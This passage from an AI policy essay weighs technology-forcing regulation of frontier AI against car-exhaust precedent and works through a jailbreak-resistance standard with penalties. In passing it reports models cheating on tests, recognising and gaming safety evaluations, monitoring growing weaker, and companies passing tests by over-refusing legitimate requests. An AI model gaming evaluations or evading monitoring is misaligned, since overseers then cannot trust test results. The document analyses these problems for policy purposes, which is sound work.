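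Slowing unsafe companies generally reduces risk-taking in that middle range, but below 33 per cent it can also suppress fast development that would benefit the group, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Speeding up safe companies avoids this problem but usually works less well in the middle range. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewarding safe companies when the size of the risk is unknown, and penalising unsafe ones when it is clearly high.

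The lower threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the company that took the risk. If a disaster also does other people damage worth nine times the prize, safe development becomes better for society when the risk exceeds about 3 per cent instead of 33, so penalties are much less likely to be excessive. The model also assumes that safety precautions already exist and that rivals impose the penalties, so we can learn little from it about a government that wants companies to invent new precautions.

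Arbel's argument for rewards has a better historical basis. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave tax credits for work on rare diseases, and hundreds of drugs followed. Pharmaceutical companies already had money, so the credit mainly changed where they spent it, and Arbel expects a credit for AI safety research to do the same. Arbel admits it is hard to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable, but doubts that companies would go to much trouble to misuse a modest subsidy. But they could simply relabel work they already do. A subsidy could also complement a mandate by paying for early research before the mandate forces companies to use the results.

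### Delay and a moving target

When the EPA postponed the exhaust limits, new cars were already much cleaner than in the 1960s, so each year of delay added a limited amount of pollution. Delay would also add limited harm for many everyday problems with AI, but not for a catastrophe. If unassured models carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, a five-year delay would add almost 5 percentage points of risk. That strengthens the case for demanding assurance, but it also makes technology forcing a poor defence on its own, because such rules usually deliver late. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reports OpenAI's view that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". A rule aimed at catastrophic risk would need strict interim limits on what companies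 could build or release.

The target also has to stay the same long enough for research to meet it. A gram of carbon monoxide was the same pollutant in 1981 as in 1970, so engineers could build on each year's progress. AI models change much faster. Four days before the Fable 5.2 experiment, peralice had written that models often went on cheating even when a test was obvious, but Fable 5.2 behaved differently. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation might get harder as models advance. By December, Taylor and colleagues were already seeing monitoring weaken.

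A regulator could keep the target fixed by requiring assurance for one finished model before the developer trains a much stronger one. Amodei's proposed waiting period would partly do this, although 60 to 90 days leaves little time for new science. Some safeguards have also improved faster than models' ability to evade them or help others evade them, so progress is possible in some areas even while models keep changing.

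### Foreign competitors

The 1970 Act covered every new car sold in the United States, and Honda and Volvo helped show that its limits were achievable. A rule on AI sales could reach foreign developers in the same way. Arbel also proposes a tax credit for customers who choose certified AI services, and notes that Korean and Japanese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

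A sales rule cannot reach a dangerous model that a foreign company keeps for its own use or offers only in other countries. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) thinks that regulating AI's domestic uses is broadly feasible but that structural constraints weaken regulation of development at the global frontier. Limited reach abroad is a much more serious problem for AI than it was for car exhaust, because a catastrophe caused by a foreign model could cross borders, while a dirty car in another country did little harm to the air in Los Angeles.

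*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that this is no reason to give up safety rules. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a country that drops its safeguards gains only a brief lead. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they assessed it. But fast imitation means one country's rules cannot keep a dangerous ability from spreading, and China's security and content reviews are not the same as assurance against catastrophic harm.

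Abiri also writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", the Chinese electric-car maker. That overstates the standards' role, because electric cars also owe a lot to consumer electronics and Chinese subsidies. The example is better evidence for combining rules with public money than for relying on rules alone.

Governments might cooperate more easily on tests than on laws. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising evaluations to recognising them nearly as often as American models do. Regulators in both countries therefore need tests that models cannot recognise, and they could share methods without first agreeing on the same law.

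### One design worked through

Suppose Congress wants to stop the public from using frontier models to make biological weapons. It could require safeguards that withstand jailbreaks longer than any current system can. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes safeguards that lasted several hours, and this example starts from that figure. The other figures below are invented.

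In the test, five independent teams each get 200 working hours, the same budget and the same access to the model. The score is the median time the teams take to find a jailbreak that works on most of a secret set of dangerous questions. A second group of teams repeats the test, and the regulator accepts the score only if the two results are close.

From January 2029, safeguards on new models must last 25 hours, and from January 2031 they must last 100 hours. If current safeguards last about five hours, the final target is a 20-fold increase. That is half the improvement the institute measured between two generations, though later gains may be harder. The target is therefore ambitious but possibly achievable, as Karnofsky recommends.

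An independent technical body conducts the review. It reports every six months and can demand companies' data. By January 2030, it decides whether the final target is feasible. It may postpone the target once, by one year, and must publish its calculations early enough for companies to challenge them.

**The penalty.** From 2031, a company can still release a model that lasts between 25 and 100 hours, but pays:

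penalty = annual revenue from the model × 10 per cent × (100 − hours) ÷ 100

A developer whose model lasts 25 hours and earns $10 billion a year would pay $750 million in penalties in the first year. The rate rises to 15 per cent in the second year, which brings the two-year total to $1.875 billion. A $300 million research project with an even chance of success is then worthwhile if the developer puts the chance of a reprieve below 68 per cent. If only the first year's penalty applied, the chance would have to be below 20 per cent. The penalties go to companies that met the target on time, which protects the best-prepared developer.

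If no company qualifies, the penalties pay for public safety research, and the minimum for new models rises to the second-best company's score. For example, if the top two companies' best models last 70 and 55 hours, new models must last at least 55. At least two companies can then keep releasing models, so the leader does not get a monopoly. If no model reaches 25 hours, companies can keep selling existing models but cannot release more capable ones.

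The design could still fail in several ways. The testers might improve, especially with AI's help, so that 100 hours of their work in 2031 would not be comparable to 100 hours today. The regulator could partly correct for this by having each year's teams attack the same old model. A company could also pass by refusing almost every question about biology, as early airbags passed a crash test while endangering children, so the rule would need to limit refusals of legitimate requests. It would also need surprise tests of the public service to check that the filters were switched on.

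Companies might agree to hold back, because a low second-best score would keep the minimum low. Payments for meeting the target give each company a reason to break such an agreement, but that reason may be too weak if they all expect Congress to cancel the penalty.

The rule would work poorly for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards or run the model without the developer's filters. Congress would have to ban the release of such models above some level of ability or accept a large gap in the rule's coverage. Even under a ban, a foreign developer could still publish one.

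Even if every company reached 100 hours, regulators would know no more about whether a model had a hidden objective of its own. They could try the same structure on that problem by setting a dated target for how well auditors find planted objectives, but the review body would first need evidence that success at finding planted objectives predicts success at finding real ones.
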